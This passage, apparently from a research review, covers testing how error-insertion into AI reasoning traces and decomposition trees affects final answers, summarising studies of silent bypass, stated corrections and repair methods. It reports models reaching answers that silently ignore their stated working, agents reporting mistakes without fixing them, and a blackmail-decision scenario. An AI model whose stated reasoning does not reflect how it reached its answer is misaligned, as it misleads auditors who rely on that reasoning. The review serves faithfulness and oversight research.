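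Shifting a number is easy to automate, and an early experiment shows how much the size of the shift matters. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all now long superseded, on four sets of arithmetic word problems. They took correct solutions that each model had written, raised one calculated number by 1 or 101, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

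They also checked by hand that each altered number would make the final answer wrong if the model carried it forward, so a correct final answer meant the model had recovered from the error. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model recovered, out of 196 to 290 problems for each figure.

| Problem set | GPT-4, +1 | GPT-4, +101 | Claude 3 Opus, +1 | Claude 3 Opus, +101 | Llama 3 70B, +1 | Llama 3 70B, +101 |
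|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 77.3 | 100.0 | 67.4 | 96.5 | 45.5 | 91.7 |
| ASDiv | 75.4 | 97.4 | 64.3 | 86.2 | 55.2 | 91.3 |
| SVAMP | 72.8 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 83.1 | 62.3 | 93.3 |
| GSM8K | 79.0 | 97.8 | 67.7 | 89.7 | 31.7 | 79.3 |

All three models recovered more often from the large error than from the small one on every set. On GSM8K, Llama 3 failed to recover from 68 percent of the small errors, compared with 21 percent of the large ones. An experimenter who tested only large errors would have underestimated the failure rate for small ones by a factor of about three.

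In another experiment, using only GPT-4, the researchers shifted numbers by one to three and varied where the error appeared. A *copied* value had already appeared correctly in the question or earlier reasoning. A *calculated* value was new at that point. A *propagated* value was also new, but the researchers altered its next appearance too, so the same wrong number appeared twice.

| Problem set | Copied: recovered (%) | Calculated: recovered (%) | Propagated: recovered (%) |
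|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 77.7 | 32.5 |
| ASDiv | 97.4 | 74.3 | 52.7 |
| SVAMP | 97.7 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| GSM8K | 95.0 | 78.6 | 26.4 |

GPT-4 almost always recovered when the right value was still visible, and much less often when the wrong value appeared twice. This matters for subanswers that include their working. Suppose a node answers "240 + 42 = 282" for 47 × 6. If an experimenter changes only the last number to 292, the parent can easily notice that the sum is wrong. A solver that made this mistake might have written "250 + 42 = 292", which is consistent. Similarly, flipping a yes-or-no answer but leaving its reasons in place will probably make recovery look too easy.

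Untidy text can also make a model more likely to recover from an error. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random non-digit characters before the error, Claude 3 Opus recovered at least 98.5 percent of the time on every set, up from between 62 and 70 percent. GPT-4 and Llama 3 also recovered more often, but by less. An inserted answer should therefore match the format and style of the one it replaces. Yee and colleagues also recorded whether the model mentioned the error when it recovered, which affects how much a recovery can be trusted but not the number of recoveries.

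To see whether such errors occur naturally, the researchers examined 74 flawed solutions that GPT-4 had written without interference. Seven contained a calculation error that the model carried forward. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the inserted errors are realistic, but about nine in ten of the flawed solutions had something else wrong. The recovery rates for shifted numbers therefore can't be taken as GPT-4's recovery rate for its mistakes in general.

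### Natural and invented errors

Even a close imitation of a model's errors may be easier to catch than its real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) to correct themselves. They studied real mistakes in four-digit multiplication and wrote six rules to imitate them, such as dropping a carry or changing a digit. They then trained the models on reasoning that contained these invented mistakes, each followed by an admission and a correction. They did the same for 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, with different rules.

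The invented errors imitated natural ones well. For each of 100 natural errors in multiplication, the researchers generated 10,000 invented ones, and between 95 and 99 percent of the natural errors appeared exactly among them. But the trained models were far better at recognising invented errors than natural ones. On multiplication, the trained Gemma model recognised 83 percent of invented errors and 20 percent of natural ones. On Sudoku, the trained Qwen model recognised 94 percent of invented errors and 8 percent of natural ones. Qwen did better on multiplication, where it recognised 78 percent of natural errors, but it corrected only 40 percent of them, compared with 99 percent of invented ones.

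The researchers conclude that natural errors depend on their context. A model makes a particular mistake where it gives that mistake a high probability, and the same tendency could stop it from detecting the mistake afterwards. This is a concern for trees in which one model answers every node, because the parent may miss the mistakes that the node below tends to make. Substitutes should therefore come from the same question and inputs, not just from the right general mix of errors. However, the gap is probably smaller in most trees, because these models had trained specifically on the invented errors.

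A model can also write the mistakes, as in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). When Wu and colleagues tried this, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or produced an implausible one. Experimenters who use this method should read the substitutes before inserting them and discard any that are implausible or labeled as mistakes.

Macar and colleagues compared text that the model could have produced at a given point with text from elsewhere. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into reasoning about whether to blackmail someone or expose private information. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different context. They compared these with sentences obtained by sampling the model at the point of insertion until it produced one with the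 intended meaning.

The sentences from elsewhere had almost no effect on the final decision. The resampled ones had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The researchers also looked at the text immediately around each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the sentence had not been inserted after 11 percent of the resampled sentences, compared with 24 to 28 percent of the others.

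The results for mathematics differ. The model ignored 32 percent of the resampled sentences but only 9 percent of the handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also changed the direction of the reasoning more often (65 percent compared with 55 percent). Resampled sentences still had a slightly higher average score for local effect, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.5 to 3.6 for the rest. The researchers suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than strategic reasoning does.

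These sentences steered the reasoning and were not wrong results, so they are only indirect evidence about subanswers. But they suggest that handmade substitutes are riskier in trees that require judgement. If the ancestors ignore a substitute because it doesn't fit, the node will look safer than it is.

### Collecting the tree's own errors

An experimenter can get natural substitutes by sampling the node itself:

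1. Take the exact prompt for the node from a recorded run, including the subanswers it received.
2. Sample an answer many times, with the same model and settings as the working tree.
3. Grade the answers, and group together those that mean the same thing.
4. Keep each wrong answer in full, with its working, and count how often it occurred.
5. Insert the wrong answers in proportion to their counts. Alternatively, insert each distinct one equally often and weight the results by the counts.

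The share of wrong answers also estimates e(k), the node's error rate. Each sample takes only one call, since nothing above the node has to run until the substitutes are ready. A node that is wrong 1 percent of the time will yield about 20 wrong answers from 2,000 samples.

For a node with its own subquestions, this procedure finds only the errors the node makes when its inputs are right. The node can also inherit errors from lower nodes, but those are counted at the lower nodes, and counting them again would make the tree look less reliable than it is. To study all the errors that can arise in a branch, the experimenter can rerun the branch from the bottom and collect the wrong answers at its top.

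Repeated sampling also misses errors that the solver makes every time. If the solver always confuses The Shins with another band, no recorded run will have the right date, so the node will never qualify for the experiment. If nobody knows the correct answer and the experimenter uses the most common answer instead, a consistent mistake will count as correct. Grading at least some nodes against an outside source can reveal these errors.

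#### When a node almost never errs

If 1,000 samples contain no wrong answer, the node's error rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The node can then add at most that much to the root's failure rate, even if every error makes the root's answer wrong. Adding up the separate limits for many such nodes would greatly exaggerate the total, so it is better to sample the nodes together.

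An experimenter who still wants to know the node's influence can borrow errors from nodes with similar questions. If the solver tends to get other bands' dates wrong by a year or two, the experimenter can insert the same kind of error at the Shins node. A smaller model or a higher sampling temperature will also produce more wrong answers, but these may differ from the ones the solver would make. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that the ancestors may catch any of these borrowed errors too easily.

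The experimenter can also report a range by testing the most and least harmful wrong answers that seem plausible. If even the most harmful rarely changes the root answer, the exact distribution of wrong answers doesn't matter. If the range is wide, the experimenter should report it instead of presenting the result from one convenient substitute as the node's influence.

### Repairing a failed run

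An experimenter can also start from a failed run and replace a wrong subanswer with the correct one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used this method to label failures in systems where several agents work on a task together. They gave a model the record of a failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, the model proposed a small correction, and the system reran everything after it. The earliest step whose correction led to success was the "decisive error". (The paper's formula for this has success and failure the wrong way round, but its algorithm is clear.)

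Because the model that wrote the corrections had the solution, its corrections might have given some of it away. The model was told not to give the complete solution, but a helpful hint could make a failing run succeed even at a step that contained no mistake. Similarly, in a tree, a correct answer just below the root can make the run succeed even if the mistake began several levels down. To find where the failure started, the experimenter should look for the lowest node where correcting the answer makes the run succeed.

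Several steps may qualify as decisive. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also choose the earliest, but instead of rerunning the system, they ask a model to judge whether a repair would have worked. On a benchmark labelled by experts, their method picked the same step as the experts in 50 percent of runs in one part and 33 percent in the other. The experts also relied on judgement, so these figures don't show how often the chosen repair would have worked. It is better to rerun the system where possible.

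Zhang and colleagues also damaged successful runs to create more examples of failure. They asked a model for a specific change that would make the run fail, such as leaving out part of what a program should return. For each run, they stopped at the first change that caused a failure. This is an efficient way to collect failures, but it can't give a fatal fraction, because it searches for harmful errors and leaves out harmless ones.

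Repairing and corrupting the same node can give opposite results. In the tree for 47 × 36, corrupting either subanswer of a correct run makes the sum wrong. But suppose a failed run had the subanswers 1,310 and 292, which add up to 1,602. Correcting 292 to 282 gives 1,592, and correcting 1,310 to 1,410 gives 1,702. Neither repair alone produces the right answer, 1,692, although both nodes are essential.

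Suppose a parent asks the same question three times and takes the majority answer. If all three subanswers are right, corrupting one has no effect. If two are wrong in the same way, repairing either of them makes the majority answer right.

| How the parent combines subanswers | Corrupt one when all are right | Repair one when two are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adds two numbers | ruins the run | doesn't rescue it |
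| Takes the majority of three | doesn't ruin the run | rescues it |

The corruption and repair tests can also rank nodes differently when errors never coincide, because only repair reflects how often each node errs. Suppose node A errs in 0.1 percent of runs and 90 percent of its errors make the final answer wrong, while node B errs in 5 percent of runs and 20 percent of its errors do. Corruption ranks A far above B. But A's errors cause failures in only 0.09 percent of runs and B's in 1 percent, so repairing B would fix about eleven times as many failures.

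## Why the root answer may stay the same

Suppose an experimenter changes 282 to 292 in the tree for 47 × 36, but the root answer is still 1,692. Using 292 would have given 1,702, so the root step must have recovered from the error. It may have explicitly corrected 292 to 282, or it may have ignored the subanswer and computed 47 × 36 directly. The second case is a *silent bypass*, in which an ancestor reaches the right answer without flagging the subanswer as wrong. Changing the founding year of The Shins from 1996 to 1998 requires no recovery, because both years lead to the same root answer.

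An experimenter who records only that the root answer didn't change can't tell these cases apart. Three checks, done in order, usually can:

1. Compute the reference answer. If it is right, the error was inconsequential.
2. If the reference answer is wrong, read what the ancestors wrote. If one of them identifies the wrong subanswer and rejects it, the recovery was a stated correction.
3. If none of them does, rerun the parent without the original question. If its answer now follows the substitute, the parent had probably been using the question to get round the error.

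### Computing the reference answer

Computing the reference answer in code is worthwhile even when the rule looks simple, because mistakes are easy to make and easy to miss. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) gives an example in which a model grades a chemistry answer, and the grade should equal the number of checklist items marked true. The model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6, and the paper describes the checklist as supporting a 6.

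When combining the subanswers takes judgement, some substitutes will still imply the original answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) excludes such cases. It inserts flawed reasoning into a model's output and keeps a trial only if that reasoning supports a different answer from the model's own. Otherwise, an unchanged answer could mean that the model either followed the inserted reasoning or ignored it. The paper also reports how many trials pass this filter. In a tree, the experimenter should count the excluded trials as inconsequential errors, since they belong in the measure of the node's influence.

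In a deep tree, a reference answer for each level also shows where the recovery happened. If the parent's answer matches its reference but the grandparent's doesn't, the grandparent recovered from the error.

When the answer is yes or no, a parent's mistake can look like a recovery. For example, if the dates imply "no" and the parent confuses the two bands, it will answer "yes". A parent that answered at random would seem to recover half the time. False recoveries are much less likely with numbers, because an addition error will rarely turn 1,702 back into 1,692.

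### Twelve models and four fixed rules

Somov and colleagues tested whether editing a model's intermediate answers changes its decision. They chose four benchmarks in which a fixed rule turns those answers into a decision, so each edit implies a specific new decision. In two of them, the intermediate answers form a flat list, like the subanswers of a single parent.

- **AVeriTeC** (178 claims): the model answers one to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, then declares the claim supported or refuted. The edit flips subanswers.
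- **RiceChem** (1,233 student answers): the model fills in a checklist of six to eight items, then gives a grade. The edit flips items.
- **TabFact** (1,252 statements): the model writes a query that checks a statement against a table, then gives the result. The edit changes the query's columns or operators.
- **CRUXEval** (788 short programs): the model lists the values of the variables line by line, then gives the output. The edit changes a value.

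The researchers used 12 models from four families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They corrupted a model's intermediate answers when those were right and replaced them with the correct ones when they were wrong. They then presented the edited version as the model's own work and had the model write only the decision.

For example, one program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. With an input of 3, the middle value is 4 and the output is 8. If we replace the middle value with 7, the output should be 14. A model that still answers 8 has probably worked out the answer from the program instead of using the 7.

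The table gives the percentage of cases where the decision matched the intermediate answers, averaged over all 12 models in the paper's main table.

| Benchmark | Before the edit | After the edit | Both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| RiceChem | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| TabFact | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 30 | 23 |

The paper's discussion gives the first and last figures for AVeriTeC as about 72 and 49 percent, which match the averages that exclude the largest model, Qwen3 235B. That model's results on AVeriTeC look unreliable. Under one set of instructions, its accuracy was 0 percent on a choice between two verdicts, which suggests the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Unreadable answers should have their own category, or they will be mistaken for answers that ignore the edit.

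The gap between the first and last columns, which Somov and colleagues emphasise, would exist even without any bypass. A model that always used its intermediate answers, but combined them wrongly at random a fifth of the time, would score 80, 80 and 64 percent. The fall from 70 to 55 percent on AVeriTeC therefore better indicates how much the edits mattered. On TabFact, agreement was higher after the edit.

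Individual models provide clearer evidence of bypass. On CRUXEval, Qwen3 235B's decisions matched its own list of values 74 percent of the time, but matched the edited list only 17 percent of the time. For the smallest Qwen model, both figures were 26 percent. The large model is better at predicting the output directly from the program, so it needs the list less. On RiceChem, where the checklist determines the grade, the large model's decisions matched the checklist 83 percent of the time both before and after the edit.

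Models can easily bypass the subanswers in AVeriTeC because the prompt includes the claim and a written explanation for each subquestion. They reached 82 percent accuracy on average without filling in any subanswers. A strict tree would withhold those explanations from the root step. The instructions also required models to base the verdict on the subanswers but didn't state the rule for doing so. Some mismatches may therefore come from models using the examples in the prompt to infer a different rule.

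#### Corrupting and correcting edits

Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed edits meant to corrupt a right answer more often than edits meant to correct a wrong one. The difference was largest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC.

However, the two kinds of edit weren't applied to the same cases. Each model received corrections only where its intermediate answers were wrong, and the subanswers in those cases are probably also harder to combine correctly. Corrupting a correct subanswer and then restoring it in a second rerun would compare both kinds of edit on the same question. Until someone does this, a supervisor who fixes a wrong subanswer should rerun its ancestors and check the result, even if earlier corruption tests showed that the root depends on that node.

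#### Stronger instructions and a program that combines

The researchers tried telling models that somebody might have altered the intermediate answers and that these should take priority over the original evidence. A stronger version called them "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". On AVeriTeC, average agreement both before and after the edit rose from 46 percent to 49 percent with the first version and 51 percent with the second. The effect varied widely between models. With the stronger version, Qwen3 32B rose from 50 to 76 percent, while Qwen3 8B fell from 31 to 21 percent. Training Qwen3 8B to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its score on RiceChem from 52 to 73 percent, but left it at about 30 percent on AVeriTeC.

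Results were much better when the model passed its intermediate answers to a tool that applied the rule, and the tool's output became the decision. Among the eight models tested this way, the gap between the first and last columns fell below 3 percentage points in most cases, and no model's gap exceeded 3 points on AVeriTeC. Two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on RiceChem, apparently because they had trouble writing the tool call.

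Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. But the tool also prevents the model from overriding its intermediate answers, which could also explain the smaller gap. If the models had been applying the rule incorrectly, the tool should have made them more accurate. Instead, average accuracy fell from 49 to 28 percent on TabFact, from 40 to 30 on CRUXEval and from 59 to 50 on AVeriTeC, and barely changed on RiceChem. Badly formed tool calls may account for part of the fall, but it is still what one would expect if the models had often been overriding their own wrong intermediate answers.

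A node that combines subanswers in code can't bypass a bad one. Any error that changes the code's output also changes the node's answer, which makes the node predictable but removes a source of protection.

### Recognising a stated correction

Yee and colleagues call a recovery *faithful* if the model explicitly identifies the error, and *unfaithful* if it recovers without any text saying that an error occurred. Han and colleagues make this into a formal test. Let u be the earlier text, v the text that follows, and S(u) and S(v) the answers they support. Then v continues u properly if

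S(u) = S(v), or v identifies a specific premise or step in u that justifies the change.

A model that writes "Wait" and moves to another answer would fail this test unless it also explained what was wrong.

Han and colleagues applied the test to 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, including mathematics, code, law and reviews of papers. They judged 49.7 percent of the outputs unfaithful, mostly because the answer changed somewhere without such an explanation. That figure covers more than silent bypass. It also includes cases where the model was inconsistent before anyone interfered, and cases where the inserted reasoning changed neither the model's reasoning nor its answer.

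An experimenter with thousands of trials will probably use a language model to classify each recovery as stated or silent, and the wording of the prompt can greatly change the results. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in a linear reasoning trace, deleted the rest and let the model continue. Another model then classified the 15,336 continuations that hadn't followed the error, using each of four prompts on the same set. The share classified as silent bypass ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the prompt.

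People found the task easier, and two annotators working independently agreed on 97 percent of 500 continuations. The labels they agreed on matched the paper's 76 percent of the time, and most mismatches were silent bypasses that the paper had counted as self-corrections. A stricter prompt for identifying corrections came closest to the human labels. Anyone reporting the two kinds of recovery separately should therefore include the exact prompt and check a sample by hand.

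The ancestor's output format must also let it report problems with the subanswers. In their main experiment, Somov and colleagues had models write only a grade, verdict or other final result, so the models could not report any recovery. If a tree's combining steps return only a number, the experimenter could add a field for problems with the subanswers. But this changes the tree and may prompt the model to check things it would otherwise have accepted, so the flip rate should be measured with the original format.

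### How silent bypass misleads an auditor

A stated correction leaves a record that an auditor can check. In the multiplication tree, the auditor sees 292 and a note that 47 × 6 is 282, and can confirm the correction. After a silent bypass, the tree contains 1,410, 292 and 1,692 but no explanation of why the first two don't add up to the third.

An auditor who starts from the subanswers will wrongly conclude that the root answer is wrong. One who knows that the root answer is right may assume that the subanswers are right too, and reuse 292 elsewhere. Both assume that the parent used the written tree to reach its answer. If the parent ignores its subanswers, checking them gives no assurance about the root, even when they are all correct. On a harder question that the parent can't answer by another route, the same error may also make the root answer wrong.

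Jia and Mu found that recovery was most common on easy material. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a model still reached the right answer, silently or openly. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96 | 78 | 59 |
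| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 37 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 95 | 97 | 83 |

Nearly all of Gemma's recoveries on GSM8K were silent. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5 percent of trials. The size of the change made little difference, unlike in the experiments of Yee and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained for reasoning, recovered more often than the other two models on the harder sets.

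The recovery figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too low. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations on that benchmark, annotators found that 24 percent followed the error, while the paper's labels put the share at 44 percent. The automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. For this reason, an experimenter should check a sample of apparent flips as well as a sample of apparent recoveries.

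A model's tone is no better guide to hidden problems. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning traces and 4.87 for correct ones. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity scored 0.95 at distinguishing the two kinds of trace, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used surface features of the text scored only 0.59. An auditor who has only the text may therefore miss errors that can be detected from the model's internal activity.

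### Hiding the question and the working

To test for bypass in the multiplication tree, the experimenter can replace the root question with "Add 1,410 and 292." If the parent now answers 1,702, it had probably been using the original question to avoid the error. The same prompt with 282 serves as a control. If the parent can't get 1,692 from the correct subanswers, the new prompt is too hard or unclear, and the test can't show whether bypass occurred.

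The root answer may stay the same even if the question is hidden. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors at the start of a model's private reasoning, let it finish, and compared the conclusion of that reasoning with the final answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers inserted the error 3 + 4 = 6, and the model's reasoning ended with a total of $20. In its final answer, the model wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total, $18, without mentioning the change.

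On GSM8K, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right answer after wrong reasoning in 55 to 77 percent of trials, and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3 4B, by contrast, corrected the error openly in about 43 percent of trials and silently in 20 percent.

The researchers then hid the question from the model when it wrote the final answer. Silent recovery fell only from 74 to 67 percent for the largest DeepSeek-R1 model, and from 55 to 41 percent for the smallest. The researchers conclude that the models weren't just ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again. But the reasoning still contained the 3 and the 4, so a model could add them again without noticing that the first sum was wrong. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give the model only the result, "Janet uses 6 eggs", with no working.

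| What the parent sees | Ways it can still avoid the error |
|---|---|
| Question, subanswers and their working | solve the question, redo the working, or remember the answer |
| Subanswers and their working | redo the working, or remember the answer |
| Subanswers only, with names disguised | notice that a value is implausible, or guess |

Running the parent under each condition shows roughly where its right answers come from. Memory mattered little in Phan and colleagues' experiments because they had a model rewrite the problems with new names and numbers. The DeepSeek-R1 models still recovered silently in 69 to 72 percent of trials. Memory is more of a concern with questions about real bands.

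In some tasks, the parent has to see the question. For example, it can't judge whether evidence supports a claim without the claim. The experimenter can still withhold the source documents and the working. Asking the parent to rely on what it was given is a weaker substitute for withholding information. When Phan and colleagues made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", the largest DeepSeek-R1 model still recovered silently in 63 percent of trials on GSM8K.

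### Recovery from errors that models make themselves

Silent recovery is much rarer when the model makes the error itself. In ordinary runs on GSM8K, the largest model tested by Phan and colleagues reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 5.5 percent of problems. It still gave the right answer on 0.5 percent of all problems, or about one in eleven of those where its reasoning had gone wrong. One reason is that natural errors fall on problems the model finds hard, while the inserted errors covered the whole set. Another may be that models are worse at recognising their own mistakes, as Wu and colleagues found with multiplication and Sudoku.

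*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search that found no natural errors that a model silently corrected in a later step, except in cases where the model had probably seen the problem during training. A tree tested only with invented errors may therefore seem much better protected against errors than it is in use.

A study of natural reasoning failures found more recoveries, but it used a broader definition of recovery. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label failures in reasoning traces from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, then measured how often the answer was right despite at least one failure. On competition mathematics, the rate was 40.8 percent for models trained to reason at length and 17.8 percent for ordinary ones, but on a logic benchmark it was 11.1 percent for the reasoning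 models and 24.5 percent for the others. One of the failure labels was "lucky guess", defined as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so traces with that label counted as recoveries by definition.

Finding the error doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even when told where the error was.

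### Successful runs with the error still in place

Agents make it easier to see whether an error has been corrected, because their mistakes leave effects such as a wrong payment or a changed setting. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made by themselves in simulated customer service, tool use and personal apps. They restored the situation just after each mistake and let 12 models continue from there. They gave separate scores for correcting the mistake and completing the task.

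Without help, the models corrected 2 percent of the mistakes. Telling them that an earlier action was wrong, or which action it was, made almost no difference on average. Giving them a repair plan raised the figure to 11 percent. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21 percent without help and 43 percent with a plan, on a set that didn't include the personal apps. Of the full 129 mistakes, 15 were impossible to fix, and the researchers couldn't establish whether a fix existed for another 57.

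In the personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of those left the original mistake in place. Some left a duplicate payment uncorrected. Labelling these runs only by success would have counted all 84 as recoveries, although almost half had not corrected the mistake. The mistake may not have affected what the test checked, or the agent may have found a way around it.

Agents also reported mistakes without fixing them. In the customer service tasks, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the mistake in 61 percent of runs when given a repair plan, but never corrected it. To establish a stated correction, the experimenter therefore has to check both that the ancestor named the error and that it used the right value afterwards.

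A wrong subanswer can remain in the record after the root has bypassed it. This does no harm if people read only the root answer, but it can cause a failure later if another tree reuses the subanswer or if someone uses successful trees as training data. For each trial, the experimenter should therefore record separately whether the root answer is right and whether the wrong subanswer remains uncorrected.

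## How often inserted errors have changed final answers

In published experiments, inserted errors changed the final answer anywhere from almost never to more than 90 percent of the time. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers inserted, what they let the model redo, and what they counted as a change. The experiment closest to a decomposition tree used flat lists of subquestions, and about a third of its inserted errors changed the final answer.

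### Mistakes in chains of thought

Many later experiments build on a design from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A 175-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, writing out its reasoning each time, usually in three to six sentences. The researchers had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake. They deleted everything after that sentence, let the first model continue, and compared the new answer with the old one. They estimated that at least 80 percent of the mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth of the trials may have tested an implausible error or no error at all.

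They summarised the results for each set as the area above a curve that plots the share of unchanged answers against the position of the mistake. This area is roughly the average chance that a mistake changes the answer. It is 0 if no answer ever changes, and 0.20 if 80 percent of answers stay the same wherever the mistake falls.

| Question set | Sensitivity to mistakes (area) | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
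|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

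Reasoning was hardly necessary on ARC Easy, where the model answered 96 percent of questions correctly without any. A model's answers can still depend on reasoning that doesn't make them more accurate. On LogiQA, reasoning added only one point of accuracy, yet inserted mistakes changed about 31 percent of answers. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate, and inserted mistakes still changed about 23 percent of answers.

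The figure for AQuA probably overstates the harm that the inserted mistakes did. It counts every change of answer, and the model's original answer was wrong 57 percent of the time, so some changes swapped one wrong option for another. The measure also has no baseline for how often the answer would change without an inserted mistake. The model sampled its continuations at random, which may account for some of the changes.

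In multiple-choice questions, an inserted error can also lead to a value that isn't among the options. One question says that 30 percent of people own a television and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four, then asks what percentage of all people own at least four. The answer is 7.2 percent. When the 24 was changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67 percent. An experimenter who computes reference answers for a multiple-choice tree needs a rule for such cases.

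### Wrong subanswers on 1,200 questions

Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied this test to subquestions. They took 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets and used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The model reasoned by ordinary chain of thought, by listing subquestions and answering them in a single context, or by factored decomposition, answering each subquestion in a separate context.

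For each piece of reasoning, the researchers picked three steps at random and corrupted them one at a time. The same model wrote each mistake in a separate context. It then regenerated everything after the mistake and answered the original question again.

| How the model reasoned | Accuracy with no mistake inserted (%) | Answers that changed after a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 9.6 |
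| Subquestions answered in one context | 85.6 | 28.7 |
| Subquestions answered in separate contexts | 81.8 | 33.6 |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts could make final answers more sensitive to inserted errors, because the model has less information for detecting them. When it answers a later subquestion in isolation, its context contains the wrong subanswer only as part of that subquestion. A single context also contains the original question and all the earlier text, which gives the model more chances to detect a conflict.

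However, 19 of the 24 points between the first and last rows appeared when the model began using subquestions, before the researchers separated the contexts. This may be because a subanswer states a result that the final step clearly needs, while a sentence in a chain of thought may only introduce or repeat something. The mistakes also differed because the researchers used different prompts to produce them. The prompt for separate contexts included blue bananas and King Kong climbing the Eiffel Tower as examples of wrong answers, which are probably more obvious than a solver's own errors.

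On some questions, the model could correct an inserted error by asking itself another subquestion. One question was how to describe the heat level at which a shoe changes form. The model checked each option, and the researchers changed its verdict on "melting range" from yes to no. Having now rejected every option, the model asked itself an extra subquestion, answered "The melting range, or none of these", and chose the right option. In a strict tree with fixed subquestions, the root step would have had to correct the error without that extra subquestion.

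The 33.6 percent includes changes to answers that were already wrong and has no baseline subtracted, so it isn't a fatal fraction. Nobody computed reference answers either, so we don't know how many of the unchanged answers were recoveries and how many of the mistakes were inconsequential. Baseline flips may also be more common with separate contexts, where the model samples each subanswer independently. But the order of the three methods was the same on all four question sets, so one unusual set is unlikely to have produced the result.

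The version that depended most on its subanswers was also the least accurate. The same model scored 79.7 percent when it answered directly after seeing some worked examples, and this version scored only about two points higher.

### Lookups of two to six steps

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used a task in which every wrong step implies a particular wrong answer. The model receives a list of facts about made-up names and must follow a path through them, for example from A to A's teacher and then to the teacher's neighbour. The researchers replaced the name at one step with another name from the list, deleted what followed and let the model continue. The list also contained the facts needed to continue from the wrong name. They counted a flip only when the model gave the answer that the wrong name led to.

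With Qwen3 4B, text edits flipped 88.2 percent of answers in 873 trials. The rate is so high partly because the task uses made-up names, which the model can't know about from its training, and because every step on the path is necessary. The model could still have avoided the error by going back to the list and redoing the lookup.

The researchers also changed the model's internal activity at the step without changing the step's text. They ran the model on a version of the facts in which the step came out differently, recorded its internal activity while it wrote that step, and copied this activity into the original run at the same step. This flipped 76.9 percent of answers in 851 trials. Copying the activity to a random position instead flipped 11.3 percent.

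The rate for text edits was higher than the rate for internal changes by about 20 points for two-step lookups and 7 points for six-step ones. The rate for internal changes stayed between 75 and 79 percent at every length, so the rate for text edits must have fallen from at least 95 percent to between 82 and 86 percent. This doesn't show how an error's effect weakens over later steps, because the researchers edited every step in turn. An edit to the fifth step of six, for example, has only one step after it.

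| Model | Text edits: flipped (%) | Internal changes: flipped (%) | Internal changes, two steps (%) | Internal changes, six steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 88.2 | 76.9 | 75–79 | 75–79 |
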